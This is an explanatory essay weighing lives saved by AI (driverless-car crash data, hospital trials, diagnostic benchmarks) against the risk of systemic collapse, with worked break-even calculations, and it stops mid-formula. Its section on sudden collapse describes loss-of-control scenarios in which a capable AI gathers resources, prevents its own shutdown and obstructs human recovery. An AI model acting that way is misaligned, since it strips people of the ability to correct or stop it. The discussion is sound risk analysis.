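# Saving lives with AI at the risk of systemic collapse: is there a threshold?

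## What is being weighed, and what would count as a threshold?

Supporters of artificial intelligence (AI) often argue that it will save lives, while critics argue that it could bring down the systems everyone depends on and, in the worst case, kill everyone. Both claims can be true. The question is then how much danger the benefit can justify, and whether there is a threshold, meaning a level of risk above which saving lives is no longer a good enough reason to continue.

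In *Why a slowdown on AI could cost patients their lives*, Newton (2026) argues against slowing AI down because hospitals already use it to read scans and watch for early signs of dangerous infection. Newton runs a company that assembles patients' medical records from different hospitals. One example in the essay is a warning system for sepsis, which turns deadly when treatment starts late. Johns Hopkins researchers ran the system in five hospitals, and sepsis mortality was 18.7% lower among flagged patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours. Newton thinks people who want a slowdown are asking patients to accept harms "we can count today" to avoid harms that "might arrive someday".

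Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, wants AI development to pause now. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, without claiming precision. With eight billion people alive, that means four billion expected deaths, far more than the number of lives any hospital software saves.

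Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, one of the companies building the most capable AI systems, raises both concerns in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He expects that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and warns that not building it would deprive humanity of those benefits. He also calls it "reckless" to build these systems too fast.

### The terms

Harm reduction here means using AI to reduce death, injury and illness. The phrase is narrower in public health, where it covers measures that make a risky practice safer without requiring anyone to give up the practice first (Kleinig, 2008, *The Ethics of Harm Reduction*). Providing clean needles to drug users is the standard example. Jailing drug users would not qualify, even if it lowered the total harm.

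The wider usage has a precedent in *Choosing Less Harmful Alternatives* (Turner, 2025), which extends the idea to new technologies such as driverless cars. These would replace the dangerous practice of people driving, whereas seat belts only make it safer. Turner argues that continuing a harmful practice is wrong once an affordable, accessible and less harmful alternative does the same job, and limits the principle to cases of significant harm.

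The "lives might be saved" standard is the view that a real chance of saving lives is enough to justify developing or deploying an AI system. Newton's version is fairly cautious because it relies on tools researchers have already tried on patients. A bolder version covers systems nobody has built yet. In the Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*, Tristan Harris, who rejects the argument, calls it the "invisible graveyard": if AI could cure cancer, anyone who slows it down is in effect letting people die.

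A chance of saving lives is a reason to build a system, but whether it is enough depends on what else the system might do, which the standard leaves out. Turner's principle is stricter on this point because it requires the alternative to lower overall harm, including harms that are only probable. A system that cured a disease but added a serious risk of catastrophe might fail that test.

The lives saved must be weighed against three distinct kinds of danger. The first is diffuse harm, which is spread so thinly over people, time or causes that no single victim or act stands out. Suppose an insurer's software delays treatment by a few days for millions of patients. Some of them will die earlier than they would have otherwise, but no family could show that the delay hastened their relative's death.

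Systemic risk is the risk that failure spreads through connected systems. If a thousand hospitals rely on the same model to decide who needs urgent care, one fault can affect all of them at once. Most such failures would be repaired. Systemic collapse is the lasting breakdown of systems that a society or all humanity depends on. It can happen suddenly or after many smaller failures have weakened those systems, and its extreme case is human extinction. Existential risk is the risk of extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

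### How to count lives that nobody can name

People usually compare a likely benefit with an unlikely disaster by calculating expected value. They multiply the size of each possible outcome by its probability, then add up the results. A 1% chance of losing 500 lives is an expected loss of 5 lives.

Saving a statistical life means preventing one expected death in a group without knowing whose death it would have been. If a screening programme lowers the yearly risk of death from 3 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 for 10,000 people, it saves one statistical life a year.

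Both sides of the AI dispute count lives of this kind, but similar numbers can describe very different situations. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, considers a new AI model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people. The expected loss is 8,000 lives, although the model would almost certainly kill nobody and would otherwise kill everybody. A good sepsis alarm, by contrast, saves some people every year. Häggström takes the figure of 8,000 seriously but does not treat it as decisive, because decision theorists still disagree about whether to multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss.

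The count also depends on whose lives we include. On the person-affecting view, we count only effects on people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. Extinction is then a disaster for the 8 billion people who die, but grandchildren who are never born lose nothing. On the impersonal view, we also count the good lives that possible future people would have had, which makes extinction a much greater loss. Häggström cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate of 10^16 (ten thousand trillion) possible future humans on Earth, which gives the one-in-a-million risk an expected loss of 10 billion lives.

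Even someone who cares about the far future has to decide which future lives matter. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* separates the fate of the people now alive from the fate of intelligent life in general. According to the essay, AI systems replacing humanity would be an "absolute disaster" for the eight billion, but intelligence from Earth could still spread through the universe. That possibility is unlikely to reassure a reader who cares only about human lives, present or future.

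### What "threshold" can mean

People who ask for a threshold may be asking for any of three different numbers.

One possible threshold is the break-even risk, the probability of collapse at which expected losses equal expected gains. If a system saves twice as many lives, its break-even risk doubles.

An absolute limit is a level of risk that no benefit can justify exceeding. A government might decide, for example, that no technology may carry more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of killing everyone, whatever diseases it cures. People who want such a limit often point out that extinction is ruin, a loss from which there is no recovery.

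A negligible risk is a probability so small that people may ignore it when making a decision. Häggström gives 10^-30 (1 divided by a 1 followed by thirty zeros) as an example. He guesses that crossing a street is more likely than that to set off a global catastrophe, but hardly anyone would refuse to cross for that reason.

A person can accept any one of these thresholds without the others. Someone who goes purely by expected value has only a break-even risk. To them, a large enough benefit would justify any risk, and even a 10^-30 chance belongs in the sum. Someone else may accept an absolute limit, because they think nobody has the right to gamble with other people's lives beyond a certain point, but refuse to add up lives at all. Below that limit, they might leave the decision to a vote and still want cheap precautions against the smallest risks. A third person might ignore any risk under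 one in a trillion, because life would be unmanageable otherwise, and judge all larger risks case by case, with no formula or fixed ceiling.

In practice, people mix absolute limits with break-even thresholds. Häggström discusses a proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who calls the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept from AI their "Faust parameter", and puts his own at 2%. Aaronson defends this seemingly absolute limit on break-even grounds, arguing that AI might rescue humanity from the many other things that threaten it. If those threats shrank, the 2% should shrink as well.

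### A worked example

Suppose an AI system saves 40,000 lives a year and carries an annual chance p of killing all 8 billion people. Count present lives only, and count every death the same. The expected loss each year is p times 8 billion, so the system breaks even when

p × 8,000,000,000 = 40,000

which gives p = 0.000005, or 5 in a million.

| Annual chance of killing everyone | Expected lives lost per year | Lives saved minus expected lives lost |
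|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | +32,000 |
| 5 in a million | 40,000 | 0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | −40,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8,000,000 | −7,960,000 |

At an annual risk of 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is 80,000 lives a year, twice what the system saves. Intuition is a poor guide here, because such a system would most likely look like a success for tens of thousands of years before it killed anyone.

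The break-even risk depends on the size of the collapse and the size of the benefit. If the collapse killed one person in ten instead of everyone, the break-even risk would be ten times higher, at 5 in 100,000. Harris puts deaths from cancer at almost 10 million a year. A system that prevented 10 million deaths a year would break even at a risk of 1 in 800. Published calculations of acceptable risk include many other factors, such as income and longer lifespans, but the basic balance is similar.

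Different thresholds can lead to opposite conclusions about the same system. The cancer system saves 10 million lives a year. If its annual extinction risk were 1 in 2,000, the expected loss would be 4 million lives a year, so it would be well worth having on expected value, but the government's limit of 1 in 10,000 would forbid it.

The opposite conflict appears when both the benefit and the risk are tiny. A system that saves 4 lives a year breaks even at a risk of 5 in 10 billion. If its actual risk is 8 in 10 billion, the expected loss is 6.4 lives, which outweighs the benefit. Someone who ignores every risk below one in a billion would go ahead anyway.

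### What the sum leaves out

The example's largest omission is future people. Replacing the 8 billion with Bostrom's 10^16 possible lives lowers the break-even risk from 5 in a million to 4 in a trillion. The choice between the person-affecting and impersonal views therefore changes the break-even risk by a factor of more than a million, far more than any likely correction to the figure of 40,000.

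The sum also assumes that the only loss from stopping the system is 40,000 lives a year. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, disputes this for AI as a whole, arguing that investment would dry up during a pause. A pause could then turn into never building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), which wolajacy considers worse than a moderate existential risk. KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a halt is unlikely to last for an extremely long time, since people do not forget about something so useful, and calls the stakes of regulating too much "minuscule" compared with those of regulating too little. Much of this disagreement is over the factual question of whether AI development would restart after a pause. If it would not, the loss is everything AI would ever have done, rather than just the lives lost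 during the pause.

Another consideration is whether the people at risk have consented. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a bridge that is starting to open, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks the passengers, whereas AI companies have not asked the eight billion people whom a new model might endanger. In an expected-value sum, a death counts the same whether the person agreed to the danger or never heard of it. Many people would say this is a mistake, but it is hard to say what should replace it. If every person on Earth had a veto, almost no large project could go ahead.

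Risks accumulate when they are repeated. Over a century, an annual risk of 5 in a million adds up to about 1 in 2,000, but the lives saved also add up, to 4 million, so the break-even risk doesn't change. Repetition matters more for an absolute limit. Häggström points out that if a 2% risk were acceptable for one AI model, it would presumably be acceptable for the next model and for every competitor's model, and after a few dozen releases (35 at exactly 2% each) humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. Anyone who proposes a limit therefore has to say whether it applies to a single release, to a year, or to all AI development together.

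Finally, nobody knows p. Irving's figure is 50%. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. Spread evenly over the ten years, 10% is roughly 1% a year, about 2,000 times the break-even risk in the example. Such estimates cover AI development as a whole, so they should not be weighed against the benefits of one hospital system. They are also personal judgements, since there is no record of past AI catastrophes to calculate a rate from.

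Newton concludes from this that "a thought experiment should not outrank a randomized trial". That rule is sound for choosing between two treatments, but nobody can run a trial of human extinction, so the lack of one is not evidence that the risk is low. Häggström would require developers to show convincingly that the risk is small before they release a model. In the worked example, "small" would mean below 5 in a million each year, but current estimates of the risk differ by tens of percentage points.

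## How many lives does AI save, and do they depend on riskier systems?

The 40,000 lives a year in the worked example are hypothetical. Real figures are harder to find, and some are far more reliable than others. Researchers have measured reductions in injuries or deaths from driverless cars and a few hospital tools. For much of medical AI, they have only measured how well it performs on test cases, and the biggest promised benefits, such as a cure for cancer, are still forecasts.

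### Driverless cars

The largest set of counted results comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in and around five American cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The company compares their number of crashes, regardless of fault, with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Fewer crashes than human drivers | Reduction |
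|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 55 | 95% |
| Any injury | 841 | 82% |
| Airbag goes off in any vehicle | 357 | 82% |
| Injury in a crash with a pedestrian | 87 | 93% |
| Injury in a crash with a cyclist | 56 | 86% |
| Injury in a crash with a motorcyclist | 36 | 82% |

In the most serious category, Waymo had 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. At intersections, Waymo had 15 injury crashes against an expected 404. The improvement is smallest for rear-end crashes, with 88 against an expected 169.

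Nobody knows how many lives this has saved. Waymo puts deaths and serious injuries in one category because its cars have not yet driven far enough for a reliable comparison of deaths alone. Some of the 55 missing crashes would presumably have killed someone. The company has also replayed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

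Waymo has an obvious interest in these numbers, but it must report its crashes to the federal road safety regulator, and outsiders can download the data and check its calculations. A bigger limitation is that the comparison includes drunk and distracted drivers, so Waymo's advantage over a careful driver would be smaller. The comparison also leaves out freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. Unreported crashes bias the figures against Waymo, because people often don't tell the police about a collision and Waymo corrects for this only when it counts injuries of any severity.

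Cheap driverless taxis could also add traffic. Waymo cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, so injury crashes would rise only if driverless taxis drove more than five miles for every mile of human driving they replaced.

### Patients in hospital

The best trial with patient outcomes appears in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review. The trial involved 15,965 hospital patients and used software to analyze electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. When the software predicted a high risk of death, it alerted the patient's doctor. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the group with alerts had died, compared with 4.3% in the group without, a difference of seven deaths per thousand patients. Most of the difference was among high-risk patients, whose death rate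 was 31% lower in the group with alerts. Because the groups were randomized, the alerts are the most likely explanation.

*Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, another randomised trial, tested a similar tool that looked for hearts that pump too weakly. Death rates were 4.3% with the tool and 4.5% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One possible reason for the lack of benefit is that doctors didn't act differently: 17.1% of patients had an ultrasound scan of the heart when doctors had the tool, and 17.3% when they did not.

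Many of the more striking results come from studies without random assignment. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* covers 2,906 patients whom software had flagged as likely to have a cardiac arrest. Staff reassessed or treated 1,409 of them within 24 hours, and this group had a 35% lower risk of dying in hospital than the rest, after adjustment for other differences.

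Here, unlike in the ECG trial, the staff decided who got attention, so this result is less reliable even though it sounds better. They may have passed over patients who were already beyond help. A patient who died an hour after the alert, before anyone came, would also have been counted in the comparison group. Either problem would make the alerts look more useful than they are. Newton's sepsis figure has a similar weakness, because it compares two groups of flagged patients, those whose alert a clinician confirmed quickly and the rest.

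Other hospital results are promising but leave the same doubt. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Nahass and colleagues of software that automatically calls a hospital's emergency team when a patient is getting worse. Fewer patients died with the system in place. Europa Press' *Una IA reduce un 18% la mortalidad de los pacientes hospitalizados* (2026) reports 18% lower mortality with an American early-warning system. *From assistance to autonomy* cites a review of 13 heart care studies by Adu and colleagues, which found mortality reductions of 0.8% to 12%, but six of the studies were observational.

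*Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* describes a better test of cardiac arrest alerts, in which groups of patients will switch to the software in random order. Researchers will also record what staff do after an alert, such as giving stronger antibiotics or moving the patient to intensive care.

A good result from AI in breast screening can be made to sound stronger than it is. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson et al., 2026) reports a trial of 105,934 women, half of whom had AI-supported screening. The researchers counted cancers that turned up between screening rounds, which can mean that the screening missed something. The rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without (HealthDay, 2026), or roughly 82 women against 93. A summary on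 the site ecancer presents this as a 12% reduction, but chance could easily produce a gap of that size, and the researchers had set out only to show that AI support was no worse than the usual reading by two radiologists. That result is still useful because AI support can save radiologists a lot of time, but the trial didn't measure how many lives it saves.

### From a right answer to a life saved

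AI's most impressive medical scores are in diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the company's study of its MAI-DxO system, published in *Science* in October 2026. The system can request more information about a patient, order tests and revise its diagnosis as results come in. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that it correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

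The study used simulated patients, and its physicians worked alone. In a hospital, a general doctor usually refers a baffling case to a specialist or a team, but the study included neither. Microsoft plans to try the system with real patients in Boston but has not said when.

In a test closer to ordinary practice, researchers at Harvard and a Boston hospital gave an OpenAI model the cases of people who had come to the emergency room. The model matched or beat doctors at diagnosing them, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). But the hospital had already treated these people, so the model's answers could not affect what happened to them.

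A correct AI diagnosis saves a life only if the patient would not have been diagnosed in time anyway, the doctor acts on it, and the treatment works. Suppose 1,000 patients with dangerous, puzzling illnesses see a general doctor, and AI makes the right diagnosis in 470 cases where the doctor alone would not (the gap between 83% and 36%). If specialists would have worked out 300 of those in time, 170 remain. If doctors act on the AI's answer in half of the remaining cases, 85 patients get different treatment. If that treatment saves one in five of them, the AI has saved 17 lives. These numbers are made up, apart from the 470, but they show how a large advantage on a test can save relatively few lives.

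The step where doctors act on the AI's answer is a real obstacle. The review that covers the ECG trial also describes an experiment in which 50 physicians worked through test cases, some with access to a large language model (the kind of general AI behind chatbots) in addition to their usual resources. Those with access had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, against 74% for the others. Newer models may help more, but giving doctors a capable system does not guarantee that they will benefit from it.

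### Drugs and the promised cures

Drug development offers larger but more distant gains. Emma Pierson, an AI professor, points out in The Atlantic's *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* (June 2026) that even AlphaFold, the Nobel Prize-winning system that predicts protein shapes, has not yet revolutionised the field. Some AI-designed drugs have reached clinical trials. In 2025, Insilico Medicine published results for one of them, rentosertib, from a trial in which 71 patients with a deadly scarring of the lungs took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. A trial that small and short can show whether lung function improves, but not whether people live longer.

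The largest estimates of lives saved come from forecasts. Pierson cites a 2024 essay in which Amodei suggested that AI much smarter than people could fit a century of scientific progress into a decade and might cut cancer mortality by 95%. Cancer kills almost 10 million people a year, so that would save about 9.5 million lives annually. No measured benefit of AI comes close to this number, and no trial can test the forecast before such an AI exists.

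### Which benefits need more powerful AI?

The risk of building a more powerful AI system should be weighed only against the lives it would save that existing systems would not. Hospital trials make the same kind of comparison between patients who get a new treatment and patients who get the usual care. Here, the equivalent of usual care is keeping today's AI and continuing to improve single-purpose tools.

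This can change the break-even risk a great deal. Suppose the system in the worked example saves 40,000 lives a year, but better use of existing tools would save 30,000 of them anyway. Only 10,000 lives then depend on the new system, and its break-even risk falls from 5 in a million to 1.25 in a million.

Most of the measured benefits come from narrow systems, which do one job. Waymo's software drives cars, and the ECG software reads heart recordings. Both could stay in use if governments stopped companies from building AI smarter than people.

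| Benefit | Best evidence so far | Does it need more powerful general AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer serious crashes | Crashes counted over 271.3 million miles | No |
| Fewer deaths after ECG warnings | Randomised trial | No |
| Breast screening with less work for radiologists | Randomised trial | No |
| Better diagnosis of hard cases | Simulated and past cases | Mostly not, since existing models already do well |
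| New drugs | Small trials | Perhaps, to speed up the search |
| An end to most cancer deaths | Forecast | Probably |

Diagnosis is harder to separate from general models because MAI-DxO runs on them. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier report on the system, OpenAI's o3 scored 78.6% without Microsoft's additions. MAI-DxO raised this to 79.9% while cutting the estimated cost of tests from $7,850 to $2,397 per case, or to 85.5% at about the original cost. Most of the accuracy came from the general model. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, reports that this was still true in the *Science* study, where the best results came from the newer models GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

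Someone who favours faster progress can fairly reply that these models were once the risky next step. The OpenAI model in the emergency room study did better than its predecessor, GPT-4, so halting at GPT-4 would have lost some of that accuracy. The reply is a weaker argument for taking the next step now, because a 2025 model could already score around 80% on Microsoft's hard cases and even a perfect successor could add only about 20 points. For most patients, whether a hospital uses such a system at all probably matters more than that improvement.

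The distinction between narrow and general AI is also not always clear. Pierson's students used to write code to analyse medical data, and now they describe what they want in plain English and let AI do the rest. General models can therefore speed up work on narrow tools, and a stronger model might speed it up further. That gain counts as a benefit of the more powerful system, though nobody has measured how many lives it saves.

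### Andreessen's claim

The investor Marc Andreessen argued against slowing AI in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023. TechSpot's *Marc Andreessen publishes manifesto* quotes his claims that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that letting people die by preventing the AI that would have saved them is "a form of murder". His examples of deaths that AI could prevent are those from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) reports that he also thinks medicine is in the "stone age" compared with what people and machines could achieve together.

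The evidence on car crashes supports him more than it once did. By Waymo's own comparison, there would have been about 55 more crashes with a serious injury or death if regulators had kept its cars off the road. The ECG trial also supports him, since hospitals that wait to adopt such a tool will lose patients they could have saved.

Andreessen's claim that "any" slowdown would cost lives is too broad. A ban on training larger general models would slow AI a great deal but leave driverless taxis on the street. To show that such a ban cost lives, he would need to point to benefits that only larger models can provide, and he has only forecasts of those. Fortune (2023) also asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in medicine, and what about the lives that AI could end. The first question is a little too dismissive, because medical systems such as MAI-DxO improve when general models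 do, so a general slowdown would affect medicine too. But medicine would lose improvements that have not yet come, and the loss would have to be estimated on that basis.

### Pierson's reply

Pierson, whom Amodei mentored when she was a student, hopes that the most powerful AI will come later, even though she has more reason than most people to want a cure for cancer soon. She carries a mutation that gives her a high risk of breast and ovarian cancer, and she had her ovaries removed a few weeks before she wrote the essay.

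One of Pierson's reasons is that a lack of intelligence isn't the only thing holding back cancer research. AI is strongest in fields such as chess, mathematics and programming, where it can try things endlessly and see immediately what works. Cancer researchers have limited data, and collecting more requires laboratory experiments and clinical trials, which take time no matter how intelligent the person or machine designing them is. Researchers also can't experiment freely on patients. Pierson adds that hospitals and scientists have yet to make full use of the AI they already have, including programs that read medical images as well as radiologists do.

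The hospital evidence supports her point about underuse. Doctors gained almost nothing from a language model in the reasoning experiment, and in one of the ECG trials they did not order more scans. A more powerful model would not by itself fix either problem. She is also right that trials are slow, but this limits how soon a cure arrives more than how large the benefit eventually is. If smarter AI proposed better drugs, fewer trials would fail, so the same number of trials would produce more treatments.

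Pierson's argument is weakest on timing. She doubts that a cure will come soon, and says that most of the experts in a survey she advised expect slower progress than the heads of AI companies do, but those experts could be wrong. If a more powerful system achieved even a tenth of the gain that Amodei foresaw, it would save 950,000 lives a year, and its break-even risk would be about 1 in 8,400 a year. People would also die while waiting for it, and those deaths need a separate calculation.

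Pierson also argues that more powerful AI brings dangers along with its benefits. She writes that she would cheer for it if a cure for cancer were the only result. Her example of the dangers is the release of Anthropic's model Fable 5. The company feared that people would use the model to make biological weapons, so at first it blocked answers to most basic questions about biology, a restriction it called temporary. That made Fable 5 less useful for cancer research than earlier, weaker models. In biology, at least, the knowledge that could make a general system worth the risk also adds to that risk.

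## How could AI cause systemic collapse, and how likely is it?

A collapse could begin with a single event that spreads faster than anyone can stop it, such as an attack with the biological weapons Anthropic feared people would use Fable 5 to make. It could also build up over decades, as people come to depend on AI and lose the ability to manage without it. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls the sudden kind "decisive" and the slow kind "accumulative". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes a slightly different distinction, between a route that involves a catastrophe and one in which people permanently lose control of their future, which doesn't require a catastrophe.

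### The sudden route

Sienicki and Sienicki break the path to catastrophe into steps. Something dangerous happens, its effects spread widely, and attempts to stop it fail. The damage becomes permanent only if the survivors also cannot preserve or rebuild what they need. Each step requires its own evidence, so showing that AI could help someone make a dangerous virus does not show that the virus would end civilisation.

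An engineered pandemic is the most familiar example. Kasirzadeh imagines private laboratories with little expertise using AI to develop more infectious and deadly pathogens. If someone released one, it could reach many countries before doctors recognised it. Some people would die of the disease. Others would die from shortages of electricity, food and medical care, even where few people were infected, because too many engineers, lorry drivers and nurses were ill or afraid to go to work.

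An attack on infrastructure would begin with those shortages. If a cyberattack shut down a large power grid, water pumps, card payments and phone networks would soon stop too, and the crews repairing the grid would need phones and fuel themselves. Financial markets could spread the damage to countries that still have power.

The third possible trigger is loss of control over a very capable AI system. Kasirzadeh illustrates it with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligence instructed to make as many paperclips as possible. More computing power and raw materials would help it do so, and it could make no paperclips if people switched it off. It therefore has a reason to gather resources and prevent a shutdown, although nobody gave it those goals. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals lead to the same intermediate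 aims. In Kasirzadeh's account, each gain in resources makes the next one easier and human intervention harder, and nothing slows the process the way a shortage of prey limits the number of predators.

Sienicki and Sienicki are more cautious about this trigger. They don't think every capable AI must seek power, because its behaviour also depends on its objectives, the tools it can use and how closely people supervise it. They also point out that extinction is much harder to bring about than disaster. People live all over the world, and some depend very little on modern infrastructure, so a catastrophe that killed billions could still leave survivors who rebuild. Loss of control is probably the most worrying trigger in this respect, because an AI system that was still pursuing its goal could keep obstructing the recovery and, unlike a virus or a blackout, could change its plans in response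 to what survivors did.

### The gradual route

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that governments and economies serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly, though less visibly, because these systems cannot run without people. Wages make up about 60% of the American economy, and consumer spending about 70%. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders. AI could remove that dependence without any AI system rebelling or any company intending it.

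The process would begin with competition. Once AI makes better and cheaper decisions than managers, firms that insist on human oversight would lose business to firms that don't. Human skills would then disappear, sometimes before AI has replaced anyone. If medical students expect AI to read all scans within ten years, few will train as radiologists, and hospitals will need the AI whether or not it is good enough.

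As wages shrink, governments collect more of their taxes from AI companies and less from workers. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens because they don't need tax money from them. Sharing out the profits from AI to make up for lost wages could make this political problem worse, because the state would gain influence over people who rely on its payments and no longer have economic influence over it.

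Reversing course would get harder at each stage. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion. Protests and strikes become less effective when AI can do the strikers' jobs and help the police predict unrest. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this.

They distinguish two possible results. In one, people stay rich but no longer decide anything important. In the other, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford the basics. Only the second would cause deaths on a large scale. Comparing only lives saved with lives lost would therefore give the first no weight, although it would be an existential catastrophe if permanent.

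Kasirzadeh's version of the gradual route, set in 2040, ends in sudden collapse. Fake videos and propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and hackers regularly break into household devices. Society survives each of these problems, but they worsen one another and leave it fragile. A cyberattack then brings down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of news cannot agree on what to do, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

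The cyberattack in this story could also have started a sudden collapse, but the earlier damage lowers the chance of recovering from it. Using the same AI everywhere would lower that chance further, because one fault could disable thousands of hospitals or firms that no longer employ people who can do the AI's job.

### Would people let it happen?

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that humanity would survive an AI-driven collapse, as it has survived the collapse of past civilisations. She answers that the world is now far more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread quickly, but weaker evidence that they cause permanent collapse, because the disrupted economies and supply chains largely recovered.

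In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues more broadly, for scenarios in which feedback almost always makes matters worse and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička thinks this is unrealistic because people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back.

Kulveit and colleagues do discuss whether people would notice and resist, but they expect the pressure to replace people to be stronger. Events so far give Jedlička some support. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the American government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, in June 2026. The median forecast among the experts it surveyed was a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU will block or limit an AI system's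 initial release on safety grounds by 2030. But restricting a new model is easier than taking AI out of an economy that already depends on it, so early resistance is weak evidence about the later stages of the gradual route.

Resistance itself could also be dangerous. Jedlička notes that a false rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, the expectation of very powerful AI could cause major social conflict before anyone has built it.

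### Does this stretch "safety" too far?

Some safety researchers would rather keep systemic harms out of AI safety assessments. In *Risk of What?*, Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025) argue that engineers have no workable way to assess them, because such harms are indirect, take a long time to appear and depend on politics and culture. They also worry that "safety" will come to mean the absence of anything undesirable, and would extend the term only from physical to psychological harm.

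Their argument applies less to collapse than to the systemic harms they have in mind, which are mostly discrimination, misinformation and damage to democratic institutions. A lasting failure of the power or food supply would kill people, which is physical harm on any definition. They are also asking what an engineer can check when assessing a particular system. If no single product would cause the collapse, product assessments will miss it, which is a reason for somebody else to look for it. Their practical complaint is harder to answer. Kasirzadeh wants monitoring that would warn when society is approaching a tipping point, but admits researchers do not yet know which warning signs to look for.

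### What experts estimate

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the largest survey discussed here. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues answered it. Everyone received a general question about the long-run effects of machines that outperform people at every task. Nearly everyone also received one of three questions about extinction, assigned at random.

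| Outcome in the question | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, because humans cannot control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same as the first outcome, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Long-run effects are "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

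The mean can differ greatly from the median. For the question in the top row, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a mean of 16.2%. Half the researchers answered 5% or less, but a minority gave much higher numbers and pulled the mean up.

About 15% of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited took part. Katja Grace, who led the survey and wrote AI Impacts' *FAQ*, regards too little regulation as a far greater danger than too much. The *FAQ* gives good reasons to doubt that the result arose because worried researchers were keener to answer, as a sceptic might suspect given her views. The invitation did not mention risk, and people who had hardly thought about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025.

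Forecasters have generally given lower estimates. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Karger and colleagues, which asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, mostly over short periods. The question did not include disempowerment, which may explain part of the difference from the 2023 survey.

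In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute collected newer forecasts of an AI-caused catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. The forecasts depended heavily on how fast AI improves. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

| Catastrophe happens by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
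|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Experts consider a smaller disaster much more likely. Their median estimate was a 62% chance that AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and superforecasters gave 70%. Both groups most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

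Even the death of 800 million people would not necessarily be a lasting collapse. The missing step appears in a formula that Sienicki and Sienicki use, which in simplified notation is

chance of permanent loss = p × (1 − q) + d

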